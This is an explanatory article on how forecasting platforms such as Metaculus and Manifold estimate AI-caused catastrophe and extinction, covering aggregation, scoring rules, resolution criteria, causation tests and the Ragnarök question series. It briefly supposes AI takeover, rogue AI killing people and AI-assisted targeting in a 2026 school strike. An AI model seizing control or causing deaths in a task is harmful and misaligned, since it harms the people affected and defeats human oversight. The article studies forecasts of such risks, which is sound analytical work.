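# AI catastrophe and extinction forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

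## How forecasting platforms produce a probability

A forecasting platform is a website where many people judge how likely a future event is and software turns their judgments into one published probability. Most questions concern fairly ordinary events, such as elections, inflation figures and rocket launches. A few concern catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause, up to human extinction.

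Platforms produce probabilities in two ways. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and scores their forecasts once the outcome is known. Prediction markets let users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the contract's price serves as the probability. Manifold's markets use play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money.

### Metaculus: from individual forecasts to one figure

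The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. AI is one of the main subjects on Metaculus, and Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies like AI. On a yes/no question, a user sets a probability with a slider and can change it until the question closes. The question resolves as YES or NO according to written criteria. If something happens that the criteria don't cover, staff can annul the question.

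Metaculus displays a community prediction, which is the weighted median of its users' forecasts, the value with half the total weight below it and half above. It counts only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number n the weight e^√n. This heavily favours recent forecasts, so on a question with 400 forecasters, the newest 26 hold about half the weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that roughly the square root of the number of forecasters must enter or update a forecast to move the community prediction substantially, which is 20 people in this example.

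Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it. In the site's worked example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. On a question that runs from 2018 to 2100, 10% of the lifetime is about eight years, so the community prediction can include forecasts from people who stopped following the question years ago. Recency weighting reduces the influence of these old forecasts only if newer forecasters keep arriving.

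Taking a median has a large effect on questions about AI and extinction because forecasters' opinions are so far apart. Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters in January 2025, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. A gap that large requires a minority with very high forecasts. If four fifths of the group had said 1%, the remaining fifth would have had to average above 90%. The displayed 1% describes the middle of the group and doesn't show how high the minority's forecasts are. Neither average is the correct one, but a reader who sees only the median could easily mistake it for a consensus.

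Older write-ups often cite a different Metaculus figure, the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus said this aggregate gave more weight to forecasters with good past performance, then "extremised" the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%, to correct for common human biases. For an unlikely event, extremising lowers the probability. Metaculus deprecated the aggregate in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score (an error measure on which lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108. A comparison using Metaculus data, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, found that a few top performers did no better than the community prediction.

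### Why an honest forecast scores best

Most Metaculus forecasters are unpaid, though some tournaments carry cash prizes. They work largely for their score, so the scoring formula has to reward them for reporting what they believe. A score equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome would instead reward them for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance would expect 0.905 points from reporting 5%, 0.941 from reporting 1%, and 0.95 from reporting 0%.

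Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a proper scoring rule as one under which a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating their sincere belief. All of the site's scores derive from the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who reports the probability q gets ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Logarithmic scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

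For a forecaster whose true belief is 5%, the possible reports compare as follows:

| Reported probability | Score if NO | Score if YES | Score expected at a belief of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.240 |
| 5% | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.199 |
| 10% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.215 |

If a forecaster believes the probability of YES is 5%, reporting 1% instead of 5% raises the score by 0.041 points if the answer is NO and lowers it by 1.609 points if the answer is YES. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, that is a gain of 0.039 against a loss of 0.080. For any belief p, the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when the reported probability q equals p.

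The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper, but it penalizes this shading much less. If a forecaster believes the probability is 5% but reports 1%, the expected Brier penalty rises by about 3% and the expected logarithmic penalty by about 21%. Metaculus says it uses logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting consequential tail events is one of its main goals.

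Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, so a user who puts extinction at one in a million has to enter one in a thousand. It averages scores over the whole time a question is open, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without the rule about remaining time, users could game any question of the form "before 2100" by forecasting high at the start and low towards the end, because such a question can end early only with a YES.

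Properness concerns only the probability a person enters after deciding to forecast a question. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's newsletter column on forecasting, reported two critics' complaint that Metaculus's older points system gave poor incentives about which questions to answer and how much effort to spend on them. On many questions, a user gained points even by being maximally wrong. Metaculus replaced those points as its main score in late 2023. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that contests can also undo properness, because honest reporting is no longer the best strategy if only the overall winner gets a reward. The argument for proper scoring also assumes that the question resolves and that the forecaster is alive to care about the score, which would not be the case if humans went extinct.

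### Markets: from trades to a price

Traders on a prediction market can bet without stating a probability. On Manifold, they buy YES or NO shares with mana, a currency that the site gives to new users and that nobody can convert to cash. When the market resolves, each correct share pays one mana (M1) and each incorrect share pays nothing. A YES share and a NO share together are therefore always worth M1, according to *binary markets*, an older page of Manifold's documentation. If YES trades at M0.30, NO has to trade at M0.70.

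The price can be read as a probability because a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. To a trader who believes the event has probability p, a YES share is therefore worth p dollars on average. At a price of c, that trader expects to make p − c per share by buying YES, or c − p by buying NO. In Manifold's example, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, so each YES share earns 10 cents on average. Buying YES pushes the price up until it is no longer profitable, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can expect to profit by buying NO. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

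A prediction market's price reflects traders' beliefs only if the winners on either side can collect. If the winners on one side would never receive or enjoy their payout, shares on that side are worth less to traders than their beliefs imply.

Even where both sides can collect, a market price differs from a median of forecasts. Metaculus weights forecasters equally except for recency, while a market gives more influence to people who stake more. Prices on small, distant risks can also stay a few points too high because traders gain so little by correcting them. At a price of 3%, a trader who is sure the answer is NO puts up M97 to win M3, and may have to wait years for it.

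A forecast's meaning also depends on who decides the outcome. Metaculus moderators review and edit questions before they open. On Manifold, anyone can create a market, and the creator normally resolves it, using their own judgment where the criteria don't settle the outcome. Site moderators intervene only in exceptional cases. A Manifold price is therefore, strictly speaking, an estimate of the chance that a particular person will resolve the market to YES.

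Real-money exchanges work on the same principle, but traders have more to lose. A Kalshi contract has a fixed payout in dollars, and Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, according to FinFeedAPI, a data vendor. Prediction Markets World, a guide to the industry, says Kalshi uses a conventional order book, in which a buyer needs a seller who agrees to the price. Manifold instead has an automated market maker that takes the other side of a trade. Play money was partly a response to American law. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (February 2022) said the regulatory hurdles for real-money markets in the United States were nearly impossible to clear, which left smaller projects with play money or reputation.

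The platforms disagree about which method is better, and each has an interest in the answer. Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive of Metaculus, argued that traders seek profit while forecasters seek the truth, that large rewards tempt people to manipulate outcomes, and that forecasting platforms can outperform markets. Manifold defends its use of play money by citing its calibration record and the prestige that good traders earn. Both arguments rely on questions whose outcomes people could check, which would be impossible after human extinction.

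### The ladder of events

Questions about AI catastrophe cover very different levels of harm, shown below for a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Event | How many people could be left | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Up to about 7.4 billion | Catastrophe |
| The population falls by at least 95% | Up to about 410 million | Near-extinction |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 4,999 | Extinction, in some tournaments |
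| Nobody survives | None | Extinction |
| Humanity permanently loses control of its future | Any number, possibly billions | Existential catastrophe (which also includes extinction) |

A question about human extinction has to define who counts as human. One Manifold market on extinction before 2030 specifies biological humans. A trader there pointed out that it would resolve to YES if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, in which case the winners could still collect their winnings.

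Forecasts for different levels of harm are easy to confuse. On Metaculus, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), a question by the user jzima, stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. The same page listed *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), by the user Tamay, at 33% with 413 forecasters. Both questions cover any cause, including AI. The two forecasts are compatible, though someone who quotes the 33% will sound far more worried than someone who quotes the 1%. Extinction would almost certainly involve a sudden loss of a tenth of the population, so together the forecasts imply that about one in 33 such disasters would end in extinction.

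On a third question on jzima's page, forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100. For that to be consistent with a 1% chance of extinction, the chance of falling below 400 million would have to be about 5%. This estimate is rough because only 44 people had answered the conditional question and the 1% is rounded.

For a given cause and deadline, the probability of reaching a given death toll cannot rise as the toll rises, because every world with no survivors is also a world in which at least 95% of people have died. The platforms do not enforce this rule. Each question has its own forecasters and its own aggregate, and trader comments on Manifold's 2030 market include the complaint that extinction forecasts on both sites contradict one another. The rule does not apply to permanent disempowerment, which counts as an existential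 catastrophe but need not kill anyone, so a forecaster can consistently give existential catastrophe a higher probability than the death of 10% of humanity.

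## What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

Besides a death toll, the resolution criteria for a question about AI catastrophe have to specify how quickly people must die, what makes AI the cause, what evidence is enough and who judges it. Question writers have chosen differently on all of these points, so two questions with nearly the same title can cover quite different events.

### How many deaths, and how fast

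Ten percent of humanity is about 820 million people, but much of the writing on AI uses "catastrophe" for far smaller losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years under business as usual. Those estimates are no guide to the chance of losing a tenth of humanity, a death toll about 800 times higher.

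Several questions accept economic damage in place of deaths, and the amount treated as equivalent to one death ranges from $100,000 to $2 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is $2 billion per death. The thresholds in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* work out to $10 million per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts by four AI models, gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion as an example of a threshold for AI-related incidents, or $2.2 million per death. The 272-expert survey's examples imply $100,000 per death. A high forecast on a question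 of this kind may mostly reflect expensive accidents that kill nobody.

It is also unclear which losses count. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares Manifold and Metaculus questions. One commenter on the post estimated that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had an effect of around $1 trillion on technology firms. The post's author thought question creators meant something more direct than a market reaction, but found two Manifold markets whose criteria did not explicitly exclude one.

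Questions differ in their time windows as well as their thresholds. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to fall within three months. The Metaculus catastrophe question by Tamay allows five years and measures the fall in population, not the number of deaths. The two measures are the same in a sudden disaster, but they differ in a slow one because the world's population currently grows by about 4% every five years. If births continued as normal, a disaster spread evenly over five years would have to kill roughly 14% of humanity to leave the population 10% smaller.

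The Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead used a measure that required more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to be dead by its end. About 4% of people die in any five years anyway, so on a literal reading, a disaster that killed another 6% would be enough. Most forecasters, though, were probably thinking of deaths from the catastrophe itself.

### What makes AI the cause

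Question writers have borrowed some vocabulary from courts, which often have to decide which of many events caused an injury. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Nolo's *What Is Causation in a Personal Injury Case?*, a guide for the public, gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign while texting, and notes that one accident can have several but-for causes.

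The but-for test counts a great many events as causes. In a hypothetical from Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a driver has a minor collision with a leading trauma surgeon's car. The surgeon has to wait for a taxi, so a less experienced intern treats a patient, who dies. The collision is a but-for cause of the worse treatment, but few people would say that the driver killed the patient.

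Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which limits responsibility to causes that are close enough or important enough. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls the distinction between factual and proximate causation fundamental. In a Texas case described in IRMI's *Texas Supreme Court Gets It Right*, the crash would not have happened if a truck had not been on that road at that moment. The court held that this was a mere "happenstance of time and place" and that negligence had to be a "substantial factor" in the injury. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* describes a different requirement, that the harm be a foreseeable consequence of the negligence.

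A contributing cause, in the everyday sense, makes an outcome more likely or worse, though the outcome might well have happened without it. It doesn't have to pass either test. If armies, laboratories and power grids all use AI, it will probably contribute to almost any large disaster.

The Metaculus question on AI's share of global catastrophes is part of the *Ragnarök Question Series*. Its criteria, which *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes, cover a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" means that AI has to matter more than the human decisions, weapons or viruses involved, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The question's title adds to the difficulty because it includes the term "failure-mode", which suggests an AI that went wrong. If autonomous weapons killed a billion people exactly as their owners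 intended, the deaths would result from the deployment of AI, but it would be odd to call them a failure of the AI.

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, a market with eight traders, is much narrower. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators". The market excludes incidents in which operators knew the risks and ignored them, as well as deaths from human decisions, including war, in which AI was only a tool or assistant.

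This nearly reverses the legal test of foreseeability. If a company knew its system might cause a deadly blackout and released it anyway, a plaintiff could more easily show proximate cause, but the deaths would not count on Manifold. Abungu (2026) discusses autonomous systems that cause harm in ways no human explicitly foresaw. Deaths caused this way would fit the market's criteria well, but courts would struggle to assign responsibility for them.

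Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* offers traders four answers: nuclear, AI, pandemic and climate. A disaster qualifies if it kills 100,000 people or displaces more than 10 million within a year. AI can cause the harm intentionally, accidentally or collaterally, and it "may further instigate these or any other disasters". If it does, the market resolves equally to AI and to the main cause of the deaths or displacement, so a nuclear war set off by AI would resolve half to AI and half to nuclear.

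The four AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard forecast the likelihood of a global catastrophe in which AI was "the proximate cause". A lawyer would take this phrase to rule out remote causes, but the institute has also used it more broadly. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, a question on nuclear weapons treated them as a proximate cause of any deaths that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" their substantial involvement within the previous year. Deaths in a nuclear winter counted along with deaths from the explosions.

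The Metaculus question on a population below 5,000 applies the same but-for test and one-year limit to AI. An AI model that applied this test for "proximate cause" would be forecasting a wider set of events than one that applied a court's definition.

These differences probably affect the forecasts. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares Manifold markets from around the start of 2025. One set counted a disaster only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and excluded harm done on an authorised person's orders. A separate market on 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage "directly attributable" to AI also counted misuse by people. It stood at 32% for the period before 2030, higher than the stricter set's market on 100,000 deaths before 2029. The post attributes the gap mainly to the inclusion of misuse and economic damage. The extra year may also explain some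 of it, and few people had traded in the stricter set.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the four wordings to the same events. In the pandemic and the nuclear war, more than 10% of humanity dies within a year, so the only question is whether AI counts as the cause.

| Event | Metaculus: results "principally" from AI | Manifold: rogue AI | Manifold: next disaster | Forecasting Research Institute: AI as proximate cause |
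|---|---|---|---|---|
| People design a pandemic with AI help | Doubtful | No | Pandemic, perhaps shared with AI | Yes on the but-for reading, if they could not have done it without AI |
| A false AI warning leads to nuclear war | Arguable | No, if people ordered the launch | Half AI, half nuclear | Yes on the but-for reading |
| AI takes over and kills few people | No | No | Only if it displaces more than 10 million people | No, but a separate question covers disempowerment |
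| Humanity slowly declines after losing control to AI | No, if the population never falls 10% in five years | Only if AI kills 1 million people within 365 days | Possibly | Probably not, but a separate question covers disempowerment |

Whether a pandemic built with AI counts as an AI catastrophe matters most for interpreting the forecasts, because many people consider such a pandemic one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to mass death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will very probably cause human extinction, commented on the market about the death of 5% of humans. He argued that in most scenarios where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone. He thought the most likely exception was somebody using a less advanced AI to build a pandemic, and he asked, "Would that even count?" The market's short title does not specify whether it would.

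*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) counts malicious use of AI as a cause of AI catastrophe. The study had AI models pick the most likely primary cause of an AI disaster from four options, one of which was "malicious use", including bioterrorism with AI-designed pathogens. Its 10% figure and the price on a rogue-AI market are therefore forecasts of different events.

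Under a but-for test, whether AI caused the disaster depends on the skills of the people who built the pathogen. AI is a but-for cause if they were amateurs who could not have done the work without it, but only a contributing cause if they were expert virologists whom it saved three months, because they would probably have succeeded anyway. Investigators would have to establish how skilled the builders were after hundreds of millions of people had died, quite possibly including the builders themselves.

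Under the 2022 tournament question, nuclear weapons were not a proximate cause of an event if they could have failed unexpectedly without making it much less likely. Applying the same test to AI in the nuclear war example means asking whether the leaders would have launched that day without the false alarm. They might have if the two countries were already on the brink of war. The war would not count in the rogue-AI market in either case, because people chose to launch, the AI was an adviser, and the market's rules exclude war.

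An AI takeover that killed few people would not count as a catastrophe under any definition that requires many deaths, even though many people who worry about AI would consider it the worst event in history. The institute's dashboard has a separate forecast for AI-enabled human disempowerment, which covers such a takeover and may have been added for that reason. A forecaster who expects AI to seize control but keep people alive would look optimistic to anyone who saw only the catastrophe forecast.

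Even a low threshold can exclude a slow decline. Suppose AI systems take control in 2030 and the population then shrinks by 2% a year. It would fall by 9.6% in each five-year period, just short of the 10% that Metaculus requires. By 2100 the population would have fallen by about three quarters without a catastrophe under the question's definition. The series' near-extinction questions would also exclude this case, because they require a 10% fall within five years as well as a 95% fall within 25.

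### The school in Minab

A real dispute of this kind, on a much smaller scale, arose during the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human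 makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

The death toll is more than twice the 50-death threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, so whether the event qualifies depends on whether it was "AI-driven". Forecasters in that survey evidently thought that military cases could qualify. The Institute lists "autonomous or AI-assisted military systems" among the paths they mentioned most often, behind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. But an AI-assisted strike that a person approved is a borderline case of an "AI-driven" event.

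Under the but-for test, whether AI caused the strike depends on which alternative one imagines. If planners without Maven had worked from the same outdated intelligence, they might have chosen the same building, and AI would not be a but-for cause. If they could not have prepared so many targets so quickly without it, they might have struck fewer places or had time to notice the school. In that case, AI was a but-for cause even if the software worked as designed. A "substantial factor" test would give more weight to the reported over-reliance on AI, but someone would have to decide how much reliance is too much.

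The strike fits Manifold's market on 100 lost lives better than its rogue-AI market, which excludes war outright. The criteria for the 100-lives market require the incident to be a direct consequence of a sufficiently advanced AI's "decisions, actions or output", and a recommended target is an output. They also require that the incident would not have happened without AI, which the public evidence doesn't establish. A careful resolver would wait for the Pentagon's findings, but these may never be detailed enough to answer the question. Because armies already use AI widely and keep most of the relevant records secret, any forecast of smaller AI disasters is partly a guess about how the resolver will treat AI-assisted killing in war.

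### Why shares by cause need not add up to 100%

Suppose again that a false alarm from an AI system sets off a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The deaths required both the alarm and the warheads, so AI and nuclear weapons each pass the but-for test for every death. If separate questions on the two causes both used that test, both would resolve to YES, and each cause would account for 100% of the deaths.

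The but-for test can also exclude catastrophes that AI caused. If two companies' AI systems independently released pathogens, and either pathogen alone would have killed the same people, neither system would be a but-for cause, because the other pathogen would have killed the victims anyway. Weigand (2019) describes how courts and litigants have increasingly turned to the substantial-factor test when an injury has several causes.

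Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* allows for overlapping causes. Several answers can resolve to YES, and under its criteria every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor counts as responsible. The market had nine traders, and the prices of its 13 answers added up to 365%.

The market on the next disaster splits the payout instead, so its four prices add up to 100%. At one point, with 96 traders, AI's price was 13%. That could reflect either a 13% chance of a disaster due to AI alone or a 26% chance of a pandemic instigated by AI, because such a pandemic would pay AI's backers only half.

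The Ragnarök series has a separate question for each cause. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 post by the series' author, warns that one catastrophe could make another worse. A commenter on the post added that more than one could happen by 2100, for instance a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. For both reasons, subtracting the sum of the named causes' shares from 100% does not give the risk from unknown causes.

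Overlap between AI and other causes may become harder to avoid as AI spreads. In the institute's 2026 survey, forecasters who attributed much of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI paths as substantial risks of their own. Some of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, but some is only about which catastrophes count as caused by AI, so two people who expect the same wars and pandemics could still report very different shares for AI.

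### Who decides, and whether anyone can

The creator of a Manifold market normally resolves it, so traders have to predict how the creator will rule as well as what will happen. Suppose a trader sees a 4% chance that a rogue AI kills a million people and a separate 10% chance that people do so with an AI-designed pathogen. If the trader thinks the creator is equally likely to count or reject the pathogen case, a YES share is worth about 4% + 5% = 9% of its full payout. If the creator then announces that human misuse does not count, the value drops to 4%, although the trader's view of the danger has not changed.

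Some market creators leave much of the definition open. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* concerns the interval between the hundredth death from "agentic" AI and an event that kills a billion people. Its description lists the method for identifying those first 100 deaths as "TBD". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, asked whether 100 deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants would count, and was told they would not, because people currently take the blame for such errors. On that approach, the count of AI deaths depends partly on whom people blame, so it could rise without any change in what AI does if hospitals began to blame the software.

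Question writers can also leave the judgment to others. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster, what will be the main cause?* relies on a consensus of authoritative sources and resolves to N/A if there isn't one. Its prices therefore apply only to disasters whose cause experts could agree on, which probably excludes many complicated ones. Metaculus has a resolution council for ambiguous or disputed outcomes, according to Longterm Wiki. The 2022 tournament question on nuclear weapons provided for a panel of experts if reasonable people disagreed about whether the event had occurred. A panel is less arbitrary than one anonymous creator, but it still needs enough evidence about what the AI did.

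Whoever is responsible for resolving a question may also be gone before it can be resolved. Manifold's market on the next disaster has no fixed end, and when its closing date came up, a user asked the moderators to extend it and they soon did, but this only works while Manifold has moderators. Many questions on AI catastrophe run to 2100. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one commenter roughly guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of still existing then, and that a given user has a 1% chance of being alive.

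A catastrophe would make it even less likely that anyone resolves the question. Bensinger pointed out that the market on agentic deaths resolves only if AI kills at least a billion people, and that very few people expect Manifold to survive that. He suggested asking whether AI will directly cause more than 100 deaths in a sudden disaster before it can do all the major kinds of work in a hard science. People could check the outcome, though they would still have to agree on what "directly" means.

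## The Metaculus questions on global catastrophe and AI's share of it

The usual Metaculus figure for the chance that AI cuts the human population by a tenth this century is the product of two forecasts, and the figure for near-extinction is the product of three. All three forecasts belong to the *Ragnarök Question Series*, which Tamay Besiroglu began in October 2018. *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) updated the results a year later and added a tool for visualising them. According to its Metaculus overview, the series aims to analyse the catastrophes most likely to befall humanity and identify "potential causes of our collective demise".

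### How the series works

The series starts with Tamay's question on a 10% fall in population by 2100. A second set of questions is conditional on such a catastrophe and covers its cause: AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology, natural pandemics, or "other risks". Most of these causes also have a question on whether a catastrophe of that kind would reduce the population by 95% or more. The table lists the three questions that lead to an AI figure and gives each a short name.

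| Short name | What it covers | Latest forecast found | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10% fall in population within five years, before 2100 | 35% (November 2025) | 413 |
| AI's share | If a catastrophe happens, whether AI is the cause | 25% (June 2026) | 468 |
| AI severity | If AI causes a catastrophe, whether the population falls by 95% | 30% (September and November 2025) | 309 |

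The catastrophe forecast times AI's share gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that result times the severity forecast gives the chance of near-extinction from AI:

- AI catastrophe: 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8%
- Near-extinction from AI: 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%

The figure for AI's share is seven months newer than the other two. Using the October 2025 share, which was 27% on Metaculus with 433 forecasters, would make the results 9.5% and 2.8%, so mixing the dates makes little difference here. The severity forecast is a bigger concern because it has moved so much. The related questions on Tamay's catastrophe page show it at 22% in August 2025, which would put near-extinction from AI at 1.9%. In October 2024 it was 68% on Metaculus, and the three forecasts from that day put near-extinction from AI at 7.5%.

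Forecasters also disagree widely on both questions. The middle half of forecasts on the catastrophe question ran from 10% to 60% in August 2025. For AI's share, an earlier copy of the Metaculus page, with 384 forecasters, shows a range of 10% to 66.6%. A forecaster at the low end of both ranges would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and one at the high end of both would put it at 40%.

AI's share depends on how dangerous everything else is, as well as on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and all other causes together 26%, which adds up to 35% if the causes don't overlap. AI's share is then about 26%. If a nuclear disarmament treaty halved the risk from the other causes to 13%, the total would fall to 22% and AI's share would rise to 41%, though AI was as dangerous as before. If forecasters updated the share but forgot to update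 the catastrophe question, multiplying the two would put the risk from AI at about 14% (35% × 41%) instead of 9%.

### AI's part in near-extinction

AI stands out in the series mainly because of the severity forecasts. The last full set of results in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, from 24 September 2023, uses the Metaculus Prediction, not the community prediction. The last column below is the near-extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

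| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Implied severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% |

Forecasters considered AI about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, and more than 50 times as likely to cause near-extinction. They presumably thought that a war or a virus would leave many people alive, while a hostile AI could search for any survivors. The community prediction has a similar but weaker pattern. In September 2026, the Metaculus severity forecast for a biological catastrophe, from 166 forecasters, was 7%, compared with 30% for AI.

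The text under the 2023 table still gives the total chance of near-extinction as about 1.9%, the sum of the June 2022 figures, because the author didn't update it. The 2023 figures add up to 3.66%.

Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, explains how to combine the causes into a total. If pᵢ is the chance that cause i produces a near-extinction, then

pᵢ = P(catastrophe) × P(cause i, given a catastrophe) × P(95% fall, given a catastrophe from cause i)

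and the total is the sum of the pᵢ. With the Metaculus Predictions of the time, this came to 3.67%, of which AI made up about 70%. Adding the causes up is correct only if no two of them can both produce a near-extinction. If they are independent instead, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which came to 3.64%. The two methods nearly agree because each pᵢ is small, so the chance of two happening together is tiny. Whatever the overlap, the total can't be lower than the largest single cause, which was AI at 2.6%.

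The essay then argues that the causes are probably positively correlated, since a nuclear war might make biological warfare more likely, and that 3.67% is therefore closer to the truth than 3.64%. This seems backwards. If the probability of each cause stays fixed, positive correlation makes the causes more likely to occur together, so the chance that at least one occurs is lower than it would be under independence. Correlation would therefore move the total down from 3.64% towards 2.6%. The error is at most about one percentage point and doesn't change the essay's main finding about AI's share of the total.

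### The direct questions

Metaculus also has standalone questions on extinction. jzima's question on extinction from any cause has far more forecasters than any question in the series, with 1,285 in January 2025. The community prediction was 1% both then and in October 2025, and the January range was 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus accepts no probability below 0.1%. If the range covers the middle half of forecasts, as it does on the site's other questions, about a quarter of the weight was at that minimum, and some of those forecasters would probably have gone lower.

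The question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 is newer and has far fewer forecasters. The user lbiii opened it in August 2024, and it stood at 2% with 76 forecasters in October 2025. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a deadline that depends on when AGI arrives, and it also stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters.

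Forecasters gave AI a 2% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but gave all causes together a 1% chance of making humanity extinct by 2100. These figures look odd together, but they are consistent if some people survive until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces the population that far.

### The complaint that Metaculus contradicts itself

*Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* (MichaelDickens, 2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, describes giving up on finding a risk forecast to defer to. It reports that Metaculus put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% by the community prediction, or 3.66% by the Metaculus Prediction. These are about 40 and 12 times the extinction figure.

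A commenter called skmmcj replied that these were different events. By then, the extinction question had risen to 0.5%. Another Metaculus question, on whether a catastrophe from any cause would reach 95%, stood at 10%. Multiplying 35% by 10% gives a 3.5% chance of near-extinction. The two forecasts are consistent if near-extinction leads to extinction about 14% of the time (0.5 ÷ 3.5). skmmcj didn't hold that view but saw nothing contradictory in it.

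The reply is correct but omits a step that Metaculus also forecasts, the 22% chance of extinction after a fall below 400 million, which is almost exactly 95% below today's population. Forecasters seem to think humanity could survive even very deep collapses. Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million, how many...* (2020) has a median forecast, from 56 forecasters, of 1,300 years for the population to climb back above 1 billion. On a related question listed there, 28 people gave a 75% chance that the population would recover to 5 billion by the year 3000 if it fell below 400 million and humanity did not go extinct in the following 20 years.

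The figures from the series also seem to have been old. The 3.66% is exactly the total of the September 2023 table, and Metaculus had retired the Metaculus Prediction eight months before the post appeared. The 12.16% doesn't match the community predictions of summer 2025. In August 2025 the catastrophe question stood at 35% and AI severity at 22%, so AI's contribution would have been below 8% even if AI caused every catastrophe. The 12.16% fits better with a date such as October 2024, when AI alone contributed 7.5%.

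With these pieces, the gap between 12.16% and 0.3% breaks down roughly as follows.

| Step | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the July 2025 forecast of near-extinction from any cause | 12.16% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| Go from near-extinction to extinction, at 22% | 3.5% | 0.77% | 4.5 |
| What remains | 0.77% | 0.3% | 2.6 |

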